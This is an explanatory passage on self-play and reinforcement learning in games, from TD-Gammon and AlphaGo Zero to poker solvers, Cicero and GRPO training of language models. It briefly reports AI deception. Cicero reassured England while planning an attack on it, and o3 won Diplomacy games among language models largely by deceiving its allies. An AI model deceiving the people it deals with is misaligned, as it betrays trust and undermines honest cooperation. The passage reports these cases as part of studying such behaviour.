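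The first version of TD-Gammon received only the raw board position as input and played 200,000 training games. It reached the level of an intermediate human player, about as good as an earlier Tesauro program that learned from an expert's evaluations. By 1993, a version with hand-designed inputs, a short look-ahead and 1.5 million training games lost to the expert Bill Robertie by a single point over 40 games. TD-Gammon also changed how experts play certain opening rolls. They used to move a piece to an exposed point, but TD-Gammon chose a safer move. Tournament players tried that move, and within a few years the old one had almost disappeared. The program was weaker in endgames, where exact calculation matters more than general judgement of the position.

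### Raising the odds of actions that did well

A program can also learn a policy directly, without choosing moves by comparing values. In *policy gradient* methods, the program picks actions at random according to its current probabilities, sees the result, and changes the probability of each action it took in proportion to how much better or worse than expected the result was. In symbols, the change to the weights θ is

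θ ← θ + α(R − b)∇log π(a|s)

where R is the result, b is the result the program expected, and π(a|s) is the probability it gave to action a in situation s. The gradient ∇log π(a|s) is the direction in which to change the weights to make that action more likely.

Suppose a program gives one of two moves a probability of 20% and estimates that it will win half its games from this position. It plays the move and wins, so R − b is 0.5. In the simplest version, with one adjustable number and α at 1, the probability of that move rises to about 27%. If the program had lost, the probability would have fallen to about 14%.

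Every move in a won game gets this encouragement, including the blunders. The method works because good moves occur in wins more often than bad ones do, but it needs many games to tell them apart. If one move wins 52% of the time and another 50%, a standard statistical test needs about 9,800 games with each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

In DeepMind's first AlphaGo, one network learned to predict the moves of human experts and then improved by policy gradient, while another learned to predict the winner. A later version beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, by four games to one in March 2016. Plaat (2026) recalls in *Learning to Play* that specialists had thought such a result was at least ten years away.

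### A small search by hand

AlphaGo Zero, from 2017, did not use human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes a single network that takes a position and returns a probability for each move, *p*, and an estimate of who will win, *v*. A *Monte Carlo tree search* then uses both to examine possible continuations. Older chess programs tried every move, because a harmless-looking one might hide a deep attack. Monte Carlo tree search instead samples moves and deliberately leaves some out, which Plaat says upset what game researchers had believed since the 1950s.

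The search runs many simulations from the current position. For each move a from a position s, it records the number of visits N, the average evaluation Q of the positions it has reached that way, and the network's probability P. Each simulation follows the move with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √(visits to all moves from s) / (1 + N(s, a))

The first term favours moves that have turned out well. The second favours moves that the network rates as likely but the search has seldom tried. The constant c sets the balance between the two terms. On the opponent's turns, the evaluations switch to the opponent's point of view. When a simulation reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it, and the program updates the averages along the path to it.

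In a position with three legal moves, the network might give the moves probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Evaluations run from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. In this example, an untried move has an average evaluation of 0, and c is 1.

| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Move followed | New evaluation | That move's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A (most probable) | +0.1 | +0.10 |
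| 2 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | A | −0.5 | −0.20 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.14 | B | +0.3 | +0.30 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.56 | 0.17 | B | +0.4 | +0.35 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.20 | B | +0.2 | +0.30 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.22 | B | +0.3 | +0.30 |

The second simulation goes one move deeper and finds a strong reply by the opponent, so A's average drops. In the third simulation, A scores −0.2 + 0.6 × √2 / 3, or 0.08, while B scores 0.3 × √2, or 0.42, so the search switches to B. After six simulations, it has visited A twice, B four times and C never. C's score keeps rising as the number of simulations grows, so a longer search would try it too. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations for each move.

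The program chooses its move according to the visits, which here give probabilities of 1/3, 2/3 and 0. The network on its own would have played A.

### How the loop improves itself

After each game of self-play, AlphaGo Zero has two training targets for every position in it. One is the search's probabilities, π, and the other is the final result z, +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if not. Training reduces the loss

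(z − v)² − Σ π log p

plus a small penalty on large weights. In the example, if the network had put the position at +0.1 and the player won, the first term would be 0.81. The second would be 0.97, and it would fall to 0.64 if the network learned to give the same probabilities as the search.

The search usually picks better moves than the network alone because it examines the positions that follow each move. Training on π transfers some of that improvement to the network, so the next search starts with better candidate moves and can explore the important lines more deeply. Training on z ties the network's evaluations to the actual results of games. Without it, the network and the search could converge on the same wrong evaluation of a position.

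The program also has to try moves that it currently rates as poor, or it would never correct a mistaken rating. AlphaGo Zero mixed random noise into the move probabilities at the start of each search. For the first 30 moves of a training game, it also picked moves at random, in proportion to how often the search had visited them, instead of always taking the most visited.

AlphaGo Zero started from random play. After 36 hours of training, it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat that version by 100 games to 0, using 4 of Google's specialised chips while the older version used 48.

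Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, attribute the 100 to 0 score to the program no longer being constrained by the limits of human knowledge. The score can't establish that, because the network had changed too. In separate tests, Silver and colleagues found that a newer network design added over 600 points on the Elo scale, on which a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. Merging the two older networks into one added roughly another 600. AlphaGo Master is a fairer comparison, because it used the same algorithm and type of network but started from human games and had some hand-made inputs. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat it 89 to 11. So doing without human games did no harm and probably helped, but by much less than the 100 to 0 score suggests.

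Much of the strength also comes from searching during play. The 40-day program had a rating of 5,185 with search. Its network alone, playing whichever move it gave the highest probability, had a rating of 3,055, slightly below that of the first AlphaGo, which had beaten the European champion.

### What copying human games leaves out

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves in human games. It predicted them better than any earlier program, and better than AlphaGo Zero's own network. But AlphaGo Zero, which had taught itself, played better than this network within the first 24 hours of training. Predicting experts' moves is a different goal from winning, and a network can get better at prediction by learning the experts' habits, including their mistakes.

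Records of human play contain little information about moves nobody made. A program that plays against itself can try those moves and learn from the results. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later replaced some of them with previously unknown variations. It also learned about ladders, in which one player chases a group of stones diagonally across the board, only late in training, although human beginners learn about them early.

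Self-play also provides data about the learner's own mistakes, much as DAgger does with an expert's recommendations. In AlphaGo Zero, search takes the place of the expert. Every position in the training data comes from the program's own play and is paired with the search's recommendations. If the program keeps reaching the same kind of bad position, it gets more practice at it. Unlike DAgger's expert, the search improves as the program learns.

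### From given rules to learned ones

In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) applied almost the same algorithm to chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and Go, training a separate network for each game. Their program, AlphaZero, played 100 games of chess against Stockfish, a leading chess program, winning 28, drawing 72 and losing none. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, so its network must have been directing the search to far more useful positions.

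AlphaZero was given the exact rules of its games, and its search used them to work out the position after each move. Most problems outside games come without such rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, which learns a world model and uses that model in its search.

The model has three parts. The first turns recent observations, such as the board or the screen, into a list of numbers called a hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. The third gives move probabilities and a value for any hidden state, as AlphaZero's network does for a position. In training, the program starts at a point in real play, runs the model through the five actions that followed, and corrects the model's predictions of reward, value and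 move probabilities.

This training doesn't require the hidden state to look like the board. A model of the van's journey trained this way would have to keep track of the bridge, but it could ignore the colour of the customer's door. Because the training penalises errors according to their effect on rewards, values and choices, it avoids the problem of predicted web pages that get nearly every word right except "sold out".

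MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, slightly exceeded it at Go, and set a record on 57 Atari video games. In Go, its world model stayed reliable enough that performance kept improving with searches up to 100 times as long as those used in training. In the Atari games, longer searches helped only slightly and stopped helping at about 100 simulations, perhaps because the model was less accurate there. MuZero played the Atari games well even with a single simulation, which means simply following the network's first choice. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that by the end of training the network had absorbed the benefits of search.

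MuZero was not given the rules, but the real game still supplied the legal moves in the current position and the winner. Its learned model replaced the simulator inside the search, but it still needed a real game to practise on. For the Atari record it used 20 billion frames, over ten years of play at normal speed. A version designed to need less data used 200 million frames, about 39 days of play, and still outscored earlier methods given the same amount. The model also predicted just one next state for each action, so it could not directly represent an uncertain outcome, such as a bridge that might be open or closed.

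### A chess network that never played

A network might also learn to predict the evaluations that search and self-play produce. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tried this with Stockfish's evaluations in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They took 10 million human games from Lichess and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates and would have taken a single processor about 24 years. They trained transformers of up to 270 million parameters to predict these estimates. To play, the program picks the legal move that the network scores highest, without any search.

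The largest network earned a grandmaster-level Lichess rating of 2,895 in fast games against people. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in its training data, so it can't have memorised most of the answers. The network may look ahead internally, as Leela's network does, but nothing outside it examines future positions.

The results against other programs were less impressive. The ratings below come from a tournament among the programs and are not comparable with ratings from games against people.

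| Program | Network alone | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues, 270 million parameters | 2,299 | – |
| AlphaZero | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,418 | 2,858 |
| Stockfish, as used for teaching | – | 2,711 |

The network fell about 400 points short of its teacher. It beat AlphaZero's network, which is roughly a tenth of its size, but not that of Leela, an open-source program that also learned from self-play. The networks differ in size, design and input, and Ruoss and colleagues warn against reading much into these comparisons. Part of the remaining gap may come from details of training. In *Stop Regressing* (2024), a loss that treats neighbouring win percentages as similar brought such a network's puzzle performance close to that of AlphaZero with search. The figures above already include that improvement.

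A learner can therefore acquire a good deal of strategy without ever acting, but how much depends on what it learns from. In tests, a smaller network solved 83.3% of puzzles when it learned the value of every legal move, and 65.7% when it learned only to copy Stockfish's chosen moves. Much of that difference seems to come from the amount of training data, since each position has one best move but about 30 legal moves to evaluate. Ordinary records of human decisions seldom include evaluations of the rejected options.

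Stockfish produced those evaluations by searching with the exact rules of chess. Ruoss and colleagues note that a network trained this way needs a strong teacher and is unlikely to become much better than it. Self-play avoids this limit because the program learns from the results of its own games.

The network also had a weakness in winning positions. When several moves all had a winning chance of nearly 100%, it did not favour the quickest win, and because it had no record of its previous moves, it could switch between winning plans until it drew or even lost. To prevent this, the researchers let Stockfish choose among the network's top five moves whenever both programs scored all five above 99%. The network's online games therefore used some search, but only in positions that were almost certainly won.

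### What the games had to provide

The self-play programs depended on things that few other activities offer, including a fast and exact simulator. AlphaGo Zero's search could return to the same position 1,600 times in 0.4 seconds to try other moves. A shopkeeper who raises a price can't replay the same morning at the old price to compare the results.

Winning was also an undisputed measure of success in Go. A business can choose between this month's profit and its reputation as the goal, and a program will maximise the wrong one just as efficiently as the right one.

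These programs also practise far more than a person could. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days, which would take a person playing ten games a day over 1,300 years. If each game lasted about 200 moves, its searches ran some 1.6 trillion simulations. AlphaZero used 5,000 specialised chips just to generate its games. By contrast, the most successful agent in Andon Labs' trial of real businesses had about 650 clicks on its adverts to learn from.

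Self-play also ensures that a program always has an opponent of its own strength. Either side can win, so the program can learn from the result. A beginner who plays only champions loses every game and learns little from the results.

### Losing to a player that amateurs can beat

KataGo is an open-source Go program trained in the style of AlphaZero, and it is far stronger than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program solely to beat it. The attacker played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It had access to the output of KataGo's network on any position, but not to the weights. With less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, the attacker won more than 97% of games against a version with enough search to be superhuman.

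Human amateurs easily beat the attacker at Go. Its first trick worked when KataGo used little or no search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game with the attacker ahead under the computer scoring rules. The researchers blocked that trick and trained the attacker again. The new attacker gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring. KataGo doesn't treat the ring as in danger until it is too late. Human experts have learned to use this attack without a computer's help.

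More search reduced the problem but did not remove it. With 10 million simulations per move, KataGo still lost 72% of the games. The search relies on the network's evaluations, so if the network rates the ring as almost certainly safe, the search will spend most simulations elsewhere. According to *Vision transformer*, a page on the research project's website, the attack also works on several other strong Go programs.

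In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. KataGo's developer was already starting a small share of its training games from positions typical of the attack. After this training, KataGo stopped losing to the original attacker, but a retrained attacker beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games, even when KataGo ran 65,536 simulations per move. Another attacker exploited a quite different weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason.

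For the second defence, the researchers alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. KataGo learned to beat each attacker it had met, but the last one still won 42% of games at 65,536 simulations. A new attacker, trained with under 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% at 512 simulations. *Iterated adversarial training*, another page from the project, reports that this fell to 4% at 4,096. So more search overcomes some attacks much more easily than others.

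The third defence used a different type of network. KataGo's network processes the board in small neighbourhoods, which might make it hard to detect that a long chain of stones forms a ring. A transformer can relate distant points directly, but a Go program built on one lost to the same attack.

Tseng and colleagues think this leaves self-play itself as a likely cause. When both players share a blind spot, neither exploits it, so it causes no losses for training to correct. The training data include the learner's own mistakes, but training corrects only those that a similar player would punish. More varied opponents should help, but adding them one at a time was not enough. In the nine-round defence, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and still lost to new versions of the ring that a human player would handle the same way as the old ones.

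## Strategy against opponents with hidden information

A bet in poker reveals something about the bettor's hand, and how much it reveals depends on which other hands the player would have bet with. The value of a decision therefore depends partly on what the player would have done in situations that never arose, as Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) explain in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*. So when players hold cards that the others can't see, it isn't enough to estimate the value of the position that a move leads to, as the chess and Go programs do.

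### Why bluffing can be right

*An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Neller and Lanctot, 2013) uses Kuhn poker as a teaching example. The game is small enough to work out by hand. The pack has three cards, numbered 1 to 3. Two players each put a chip in the pot and take a card. The first player may bet another chip or pass. After a bet, the second player can fold and lose one chip, or call by adding a chip, and then the higher card wins the pot. After a pass, the second player may bet in the same way.

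Suppose the first player always bets with the 3. The 1 can win only if the opponent folds, so betting with it is a bluff. The table shows how the first player does on average when the opponent holds the 2 and knows how often the first player bluffs.

| First player bets with the 1 | Opponent's best reply with the 2 | First player's average result |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Fold | 0 |
| One time in three | Fold or call, equally good | +1/3 chip |
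| Always | Call | 0 |

A player who never bluffs wins only one chip with the 3, because the opponent folds. When the first player bluffs one time in three, the opponent loses one chip on average whether they fold or call a bet, so knowing the strategy doesn't help them. A bluffer loses an extra chip when the opponent holds the 3, but against an opponent who responds as well as possible, bluffing one time in three still earns more over all the deals than bluffing always or never.

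The bluffs also have to be random. If the player bluffed every third time, an opponent who kept count would know when to call.

### Equilibrium and exploitability

A *Nash equilibrium* is a list of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can do better by changing only their own. It is especially useful in two-player games where one side wins what the other loses. A player who uses an equilibrium strategy there will not lose on average, whatever the opponent does, if the rules favour neither side or the players swap roles equally.

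Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, measure the distance from this ideal by a strategy's *exploitability*, which is how much more it would lose on average to its strongest possible opponent than an exact solution would. In rock-paper-scissors, choosing each move a third of the time has an exploitability of zero. Choosing rock 40% of the time and the other moves 30% each has an exploitability of 0.1 points a game, because an opponent can always play paper. Always choosing rock has an exploitability of 1 point a game.

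An equilibrium strategy is safe, but it may not win as much as possible. Against the player who favours rock, it only breaks even, while always playing paper wins 0.1 points a game. But a program that switches to paper can lose every game if its opponent switches to scissors. In more complicated games, an equilibrium strategy usually wins anyway, because opponents make mistakes that lose them money even if the program doesn't look for those mistakes.

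### Learning from regret

A program can approach an equilibrium by tracking *regret*, the difference between what another action would have earned and what the chosen one earned. In *regret matching*, it adds up the regrets for each action and then chooses actions at random, with probabilities proportional to their positive totals. In Neller and Lanctot's example, a player loses two games of rock-paper-scissors, first with rock against paper and then with scissors against rock. A win scores +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1.

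| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret after round 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Probability in round 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Regret from round 2 alone | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Total regret | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Probability in round 3 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

In round 1, the player loses with rock against paper. Paper would have drawn and scored one point more, and scissors would have won and scored two points more. The player therefore favours scissors in round 2 and loses to rock.

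An opponent who knew that a player was using regret matching could make the same calculation and beat it. But if both players use regret matching in self-play, the average of all the strategies each has used approaches an equilibrium, even though the latest strategy may still swing from one move to another. Neller and Lanctot say this is the point people most often misunderstand about the poker version.

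That version, *counterfactual regret minimisation* (CFR), handles games with several decisions in a row. It keeps separate regrets for each *information set*, a group of situations that look the same to the player. Kuhn poker has 12 information sets. In one of them, the player holds the 2 and faces a bet. The opponent may have the 1 or the 3, but the player must use the same strategy in either case.

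Suppose the player in that position currently calls half the time, and the opponent always bets with the 3 and bets with the 1 half the time. Calling loses 0.67 chips on average and folding loses 1, so the current mixture loses 0.83. The regret for not always calling is 0.17. CFR multiplies this by the probability that the deal and the opponent's play lead to the situation, here 1/4, and adds the result to the running total, so the player will call more often next time.

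The multiplier leaves out the player's own earlier choices, which is why the regret is called counterfactual. If it included them, the program would learn nothing about situations it was avoiding.

### From three cards to Texas hold'em

Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has about 10^161 decision points, far too many for a program to visit. Libratus, which Brown and Sandholm built at Carnegie Mellon University, started with a smaller version of the game. It considered only some bet sizes and grouped similar hands in the later rounds, sorting the 2.4 billion possible situations in the last round into 1.25 million groups. CFR then produced a *blueprint*, a strategy for this smaller game.

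The blueprint was detailed for the first two betting rounds but rough for the last two, so Libratus calculated a finer strategy when play reached those later rounds. Ordinary search doesn't work when players have hidden information. Brown and Sandholm show why in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019), using a game of rock-paper-scissors in which one player chooses first but keeps the choice secret. If that player's program looks one move ahead and assumes the opponent will choose at random, every move has a value of zero. Always playing rock then looks as good as any other strategy, but an opponent who notices can beat it by playing paper.

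Libratus avoided this by letting the imagined opponent choose, for each hand they might hold, between playing on against the new strategy and taking the amount they would expect to win against the blueprint. If the new strategy had a weakness, opponents with hands that could exploit it would play on, and the calculation would correct it. In small test games, this method always cut exploitability to less than a quarter of its original level. A simpler method, which solved the rest of the hand in isolation, made one strategy nearly ten times as exploitable.

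Libratus also added to its blueprint overnight. It identified bet sizes that the blueprint handled only by rounding, and calculated proper replies to some of those its human opponents had used most often. It didn't try to exploit the players' habits, because that would have made it exploitable too.

In January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands against four leading specialists and beat each of them. Overall, it won 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand). Its blueprint alone lost slightly to the best earlier poker program, though by less than the margin of error. The complete system beat that program by 6.3 big blinds per 100 hands, so much of its strength came from calculation during play, as with AlphaGo Zero.

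### Six players and no guarantee

With more than two players, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees against losses. In Brown and Sandholm's example, each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be far from everyone else. Any even spacing of the players is an equilibrium, but if each player follows a different one, they may end up close together.

Their next program, Pluribus, used CFR for six-player poker anyway. During a hand, its search assumed that each player might go on to follow the blueprint, or to fold, call or raise more often than the blueprint would. A one-sided strategy would do badly against at least one of these four approaches. Before acting on its real hand, Pluribus also worked out what it would do with every hand it could be holding, so that its bets didn't reveal its cards.

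Pluribus won 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands against five professionals at a time, over 10,000 hands and after a correction for luck. The standard error was 2.5, so Pluribus very probably had an advantage, but its size is uncertain. In a second test, one professional at a time played against five copies of Pluribus and lost 3.2 big blinds per 100 hands on average. These results show that the method can work well without the guarantee, at least in poker, where players gain little from forming alliances.

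Pluribus needed 12,400 processor-core hours to compute its blueprint, which Brown and Sandholm estimate would cost about $144 in rented computing. Libratus used around 15 million core hours, according to Carnegie Mellon University.

### A league of opponents

StarCraft II adds difficulties. Players command armies in real time and see only the parts of the map near their own units. A program that trains only against the latest version of itself may learn the equivalent of paper to beat rock, then scissors to beat paper, then rock again, without becoming stronger overall.

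DeepMind's AlphaStar began by imitating human games and then trained in a *league* of agents. Its main agents played against one another and against earlier versions of all the agents in the league. Other agents, called main exploiters, trained only to beat the current main agents. They didn't have to be good all-round players, because their purpose was to expose weaknesses for the main agents to fix. A third group looked for weaknesses in the league as a whole. In 2019, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players on the game's official European server.

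Exploiters make a strategy harder to beat, but they don't ensure that it reaches an equilibrium. Brown and Sandholm suggested in 2019 that the lack of an equilibrium guarantee might be why people had learned to beat programs for StarCraft II and Dota 2, another real-time game, after gaining experience against them. They wrote this before AlphaStar's final version, but the same concern applies to it. Similarly, in Go, training KataGo against known attackers did not stop new ones.

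### Stratego, where nearly everything is hidden

In Texas hold'em, an opponent can have one of 1,326 hands, few enough for a program to consider them all. In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a board and tries to capture the other's flag. A piece is revealed only when it fights. There are more than 10^33 possible arrangements, which makes the search methods from poker impractical.

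DeepMind's DeepNash plays Stratego without search. According to *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), it learned both how to arrange its pieces at the start and how to move them through self-play, using a method designed to settle near an equilibrium instead of cycling around it. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that DeepNash reached third place among the human players on Gravon, an online games site.

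Ataraxos, a program by Sokota and colleagues, brought search back. Its self-play training penalises strategies that become too predictable. The penalty and the size of each network update both start large and shrink as training goes on. This lets the program improve quickly early on without falling into the cycles that hidden information can cause.

A second network is trained to predict the opponent's hidden pieces from what has happened in the game. Before each move, Ataraxos uses this network to sample possible arrangements of those pieces. It tries each candidate move on them and plays on for up to 40 turns, with its own network moving for both sides. It then raises the probabilities of the moves that did well and picks a move at random according to these probabilities. This took about 1.3 seconds a move in its match games.

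At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees. It also played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him, and he had time between games to look for weaknesses. That makes the result more convincing than a short match would be, but it doesn't measure exploitability. An attacking program like the one that beat KataGo could search for weaknesses much more thoroughly than one person can in 20 games.

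The main training run used 16 graphics processors for a week, and the whole system cost a few thousand dollars to train. Sokota and colleagues estimate that the run used about 1/500 as much computing as DeepNash's and 1/30 as many games. It still needed 163 million games and a simulator that could process millions of moves a second. The same techniques also set records in Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and beat the best earlier programs at *dou dizhu*, in which two players team up against a third.

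Simple methods can also be enough when practice takes this little computing. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program to play a real-time war game with hidden territory, using ordinary policy-gradient self-play and a reward based only on whether it won or lost. After a week of training on four graphics processors, the program beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18.

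### Cicero divides talking from planning

In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power, negotiate in private, and then reveal their moves simultaneously. Players need allies to do well, but no agreement is binding. Self-play alone prepares a program poorly for playing with people, because copies of the program can settle on habits that work only with each other.

Meta's Cicero, from 2022, divided the work between a language model and a planner:

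1. From the board and the conversations, it predicted what each player was likely to do.
2. The planner improved on those predictions. It favoured moves that a value function trained by self-play rated highly, but a penalty kept them close to how people usually play.
3. It chose moves for Cicero, along with moves it hoped or expected the other player would make.
4. The language model wrote a message to fit those moves, and filters removed messages that were nonsensical, contradicted the plan or gave away too much.

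The language model could therefore write persuasive messages without having to work out a good strategy, which was the planner's job. Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league against 82 people. Its average score was more than double theirs, and it ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. Wongkamjan and colleagues later ran games with human players, which suggested that Cicero won mainly through its moves and was less good at persuading people.

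Meta described Cicero as largely honest and helpful to its partners. Peter Park and colleagues disputed this in a 2023 survey of deception by AI systems. In one of their examples, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to move against England in the North Sea, then told England it would help defend the area.

The two sides partly used different standards. Cicero's designers tried to make each message match the program's plan at the time, but it made a new plan every turn and was not required to keep earlier promises. It could therefore break a promise because its plan had changed. That explanation does not fit the North Sea example well, because Cicero had arranged the attack before it reassured England. Matching messages to plans evidently did not prevent deception, and the planner was not rewarded for keeping promises.

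### Language models as players

General language models can now play all these kinds of games from a description of the position. Their results are easy to misread, because a model may be able to explain a game's theory but not apply it, and it may lose through either poor choices or illegal moves.

The last two can be confused in chess. Kaggle's Game Arena, which Google DeepMind helped to set up, has language models play one another. According to Chessdom, the models in its first chess ranking received only text and had no tools and no check on whether their moves were legal. Even with excellent strategy, a model whose moves were legal 99% of the time would get through 40 moves without an illegal one in only 67% of games. The chess network of Ruoss and colleagues didn't have this problem, because its program gave it only legal moves to score.

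OpenAI's o3 won the exhibition tournament that opened the Arena in 2025. The ranking depends on many more games, and Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* said every pair of models would play over a hundred. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led in chess by February 2026, according to Kelly (2026) in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*. These ratings compare language models only with one another, so first place doesn't mean a model could compete with a chess engine. Google and other companies have since released stronger models.

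The two Gemini models also led in Werewolf, a game in which villagers talk to work out which of them are secretly werewolves. Kelly, a product manager at Google DeepMind, says the two models noticed when a player's votes contradicted what the player had said. A model playing a werewolf must also lie well, but it only has to convince other language models, which may be easier or harder to fool than people.

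TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament* reports that o3 also won a five-day poker tournament for nine models. Most played reasonably well but had trouble with bluffing, basic arithmetic, and using the advantage of acting later in a round. A single tournament is weak evidence about which model was best, since Pluribus's winnings were still very uncertain after 10,000 hands and a correction for luck.

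Lin, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, examined models' reasoning as well as their results. They trained a model to imitate good play, then used reinforcement learning on individual steps. This made its reasoning sound more expert, but its play was still not accurate enough, so a good explanation of a bluff is poor evidence that the model bluffs at the right frequency. They got their best results by letting the model call a poker solver, a program that calculates moves close to an equilibrium. As in Cicero, the strategy came from a separate program, while the language model supplied the words.

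Akata and colleagues found a similar gap in much simpler games, in a study of GPT-4 and other models that first appeared in 2023. In one game, two players preferred different activities but would rather do either one together than be apart. If the preferred activity is worth 2 points and the other 1, players who take turns average 1.5 points each a round. GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite even when its partner alternated. It could recognise the pattern when the researchers asked it to predict the partner's next choice, and it coordinated better when they had it make that prediction before each move.

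In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. GPT-4 did well overall, but it never cooperated again after a single betrayal by the other player. It was more lenient when the prompt mentioned that the other player sometimes made mistakes. GPT-4 is an old model, and its successors may behave differently.

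Diplomacy requires models to combine moves with negotiation. In 2025, the media company Every had language models play full games against one another without a planner like Cicero's. o3 was the most successful, largely because it deceived its allies. Claude Opus 4 joined a coalition after being promised a four-way draw, which the rules didn't allow, and was betrayed. The models could evidently play and scheme, but games among models don't show how they would do against Cicero or experienced people.

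Rankings like these also go out of date quickly. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Lanctot, 2026) describes a system that continuously ranks models across ten games, including social games and games with hidden information. It runs fewer matches between models whose order is already clear, which reduced the number of matches by about 62%. It also prevents a game that produces many quick results from dominating the overall ranking.

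*StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) gives recent models an hour each to write a program that plays the original StarCraft, then tests it against strong programs written by people. GPT-6 Astra had the highest score in October 2026, but its programs won only 7% of games against the three best human-written ones. People had far longer than an hour to develop those, so the comparison doesn't show what Astra could do with more time. The best predictor of a model's score was how many practice games it played against strong opponents during the hour. We would expect this if models used the results to improve their programs, though better models may simply practise more.

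## Training language models on the outcomes of their own attempts

Developers now train language models much as policy gradient programs learned Go, by making the tokens that led to good results more likely. This works best with a *checkable reward*, a score that a program can compute without anyone's judgement, for instance by comparing an answer with the known correct answer or running tests on code.

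### Eight attempts at one problem

A value function can supply the expected result that policy gradient training needs for comparison, but for a language model this usually means training a second network about as large as the first. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, introduced a cheaper method in its DeepSeekMath paper, as *OR Else* (2026) recounts. In *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), the model attempts the same problem several times, and training compares the attempts with one another. If attempt i scores r, its *advantage* is

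A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model tries a problem eight times. Two attempts succeed and score 1, and six fail and score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each success has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failure has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. Training raises the probability of the tokens in the two successes and lowers it for those in the six failures, in proportion to these advantages.

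| Successes out of 8 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

Training pushes harder towards rarer successes. The exact values depend on the formula used for the variance. Dividing by 7 instead of 8 would give +1.62 and −0.54 in the example.

GRPO also limits how far one update can go. For each token, it calculates the ratio ρ between the token's new probability and its probability when the model wrote it, and then maximises

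min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

minus a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. With ε at 0.2, a token in a successful attempt earns nothing more once it has become 20% more likely.

One problem with this method is that a model learns least from the long tasks it most needs to practise, because all its attempts are likely to fail. If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the scores. A model that succeeds 1% of the time will fail all eight attempts with probability 0.99^8, or about 92%. A model that gets 99% of its steps right and never corrects a mistake falls to that 1% success rate at about 458 steps, since 0.99^458 is about 0.01.

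The other problem is credit assignment. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that standard GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same credit. If an agent fails because of one mistake in 1,000 actions, training discourages all 1,000 equally. As in Go, training can distinguish good actions from bad ones only over many attempts. A program plays a game of Go in a minute or two, but an attempt at a software project may take hours.

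### DeepSeek-R1

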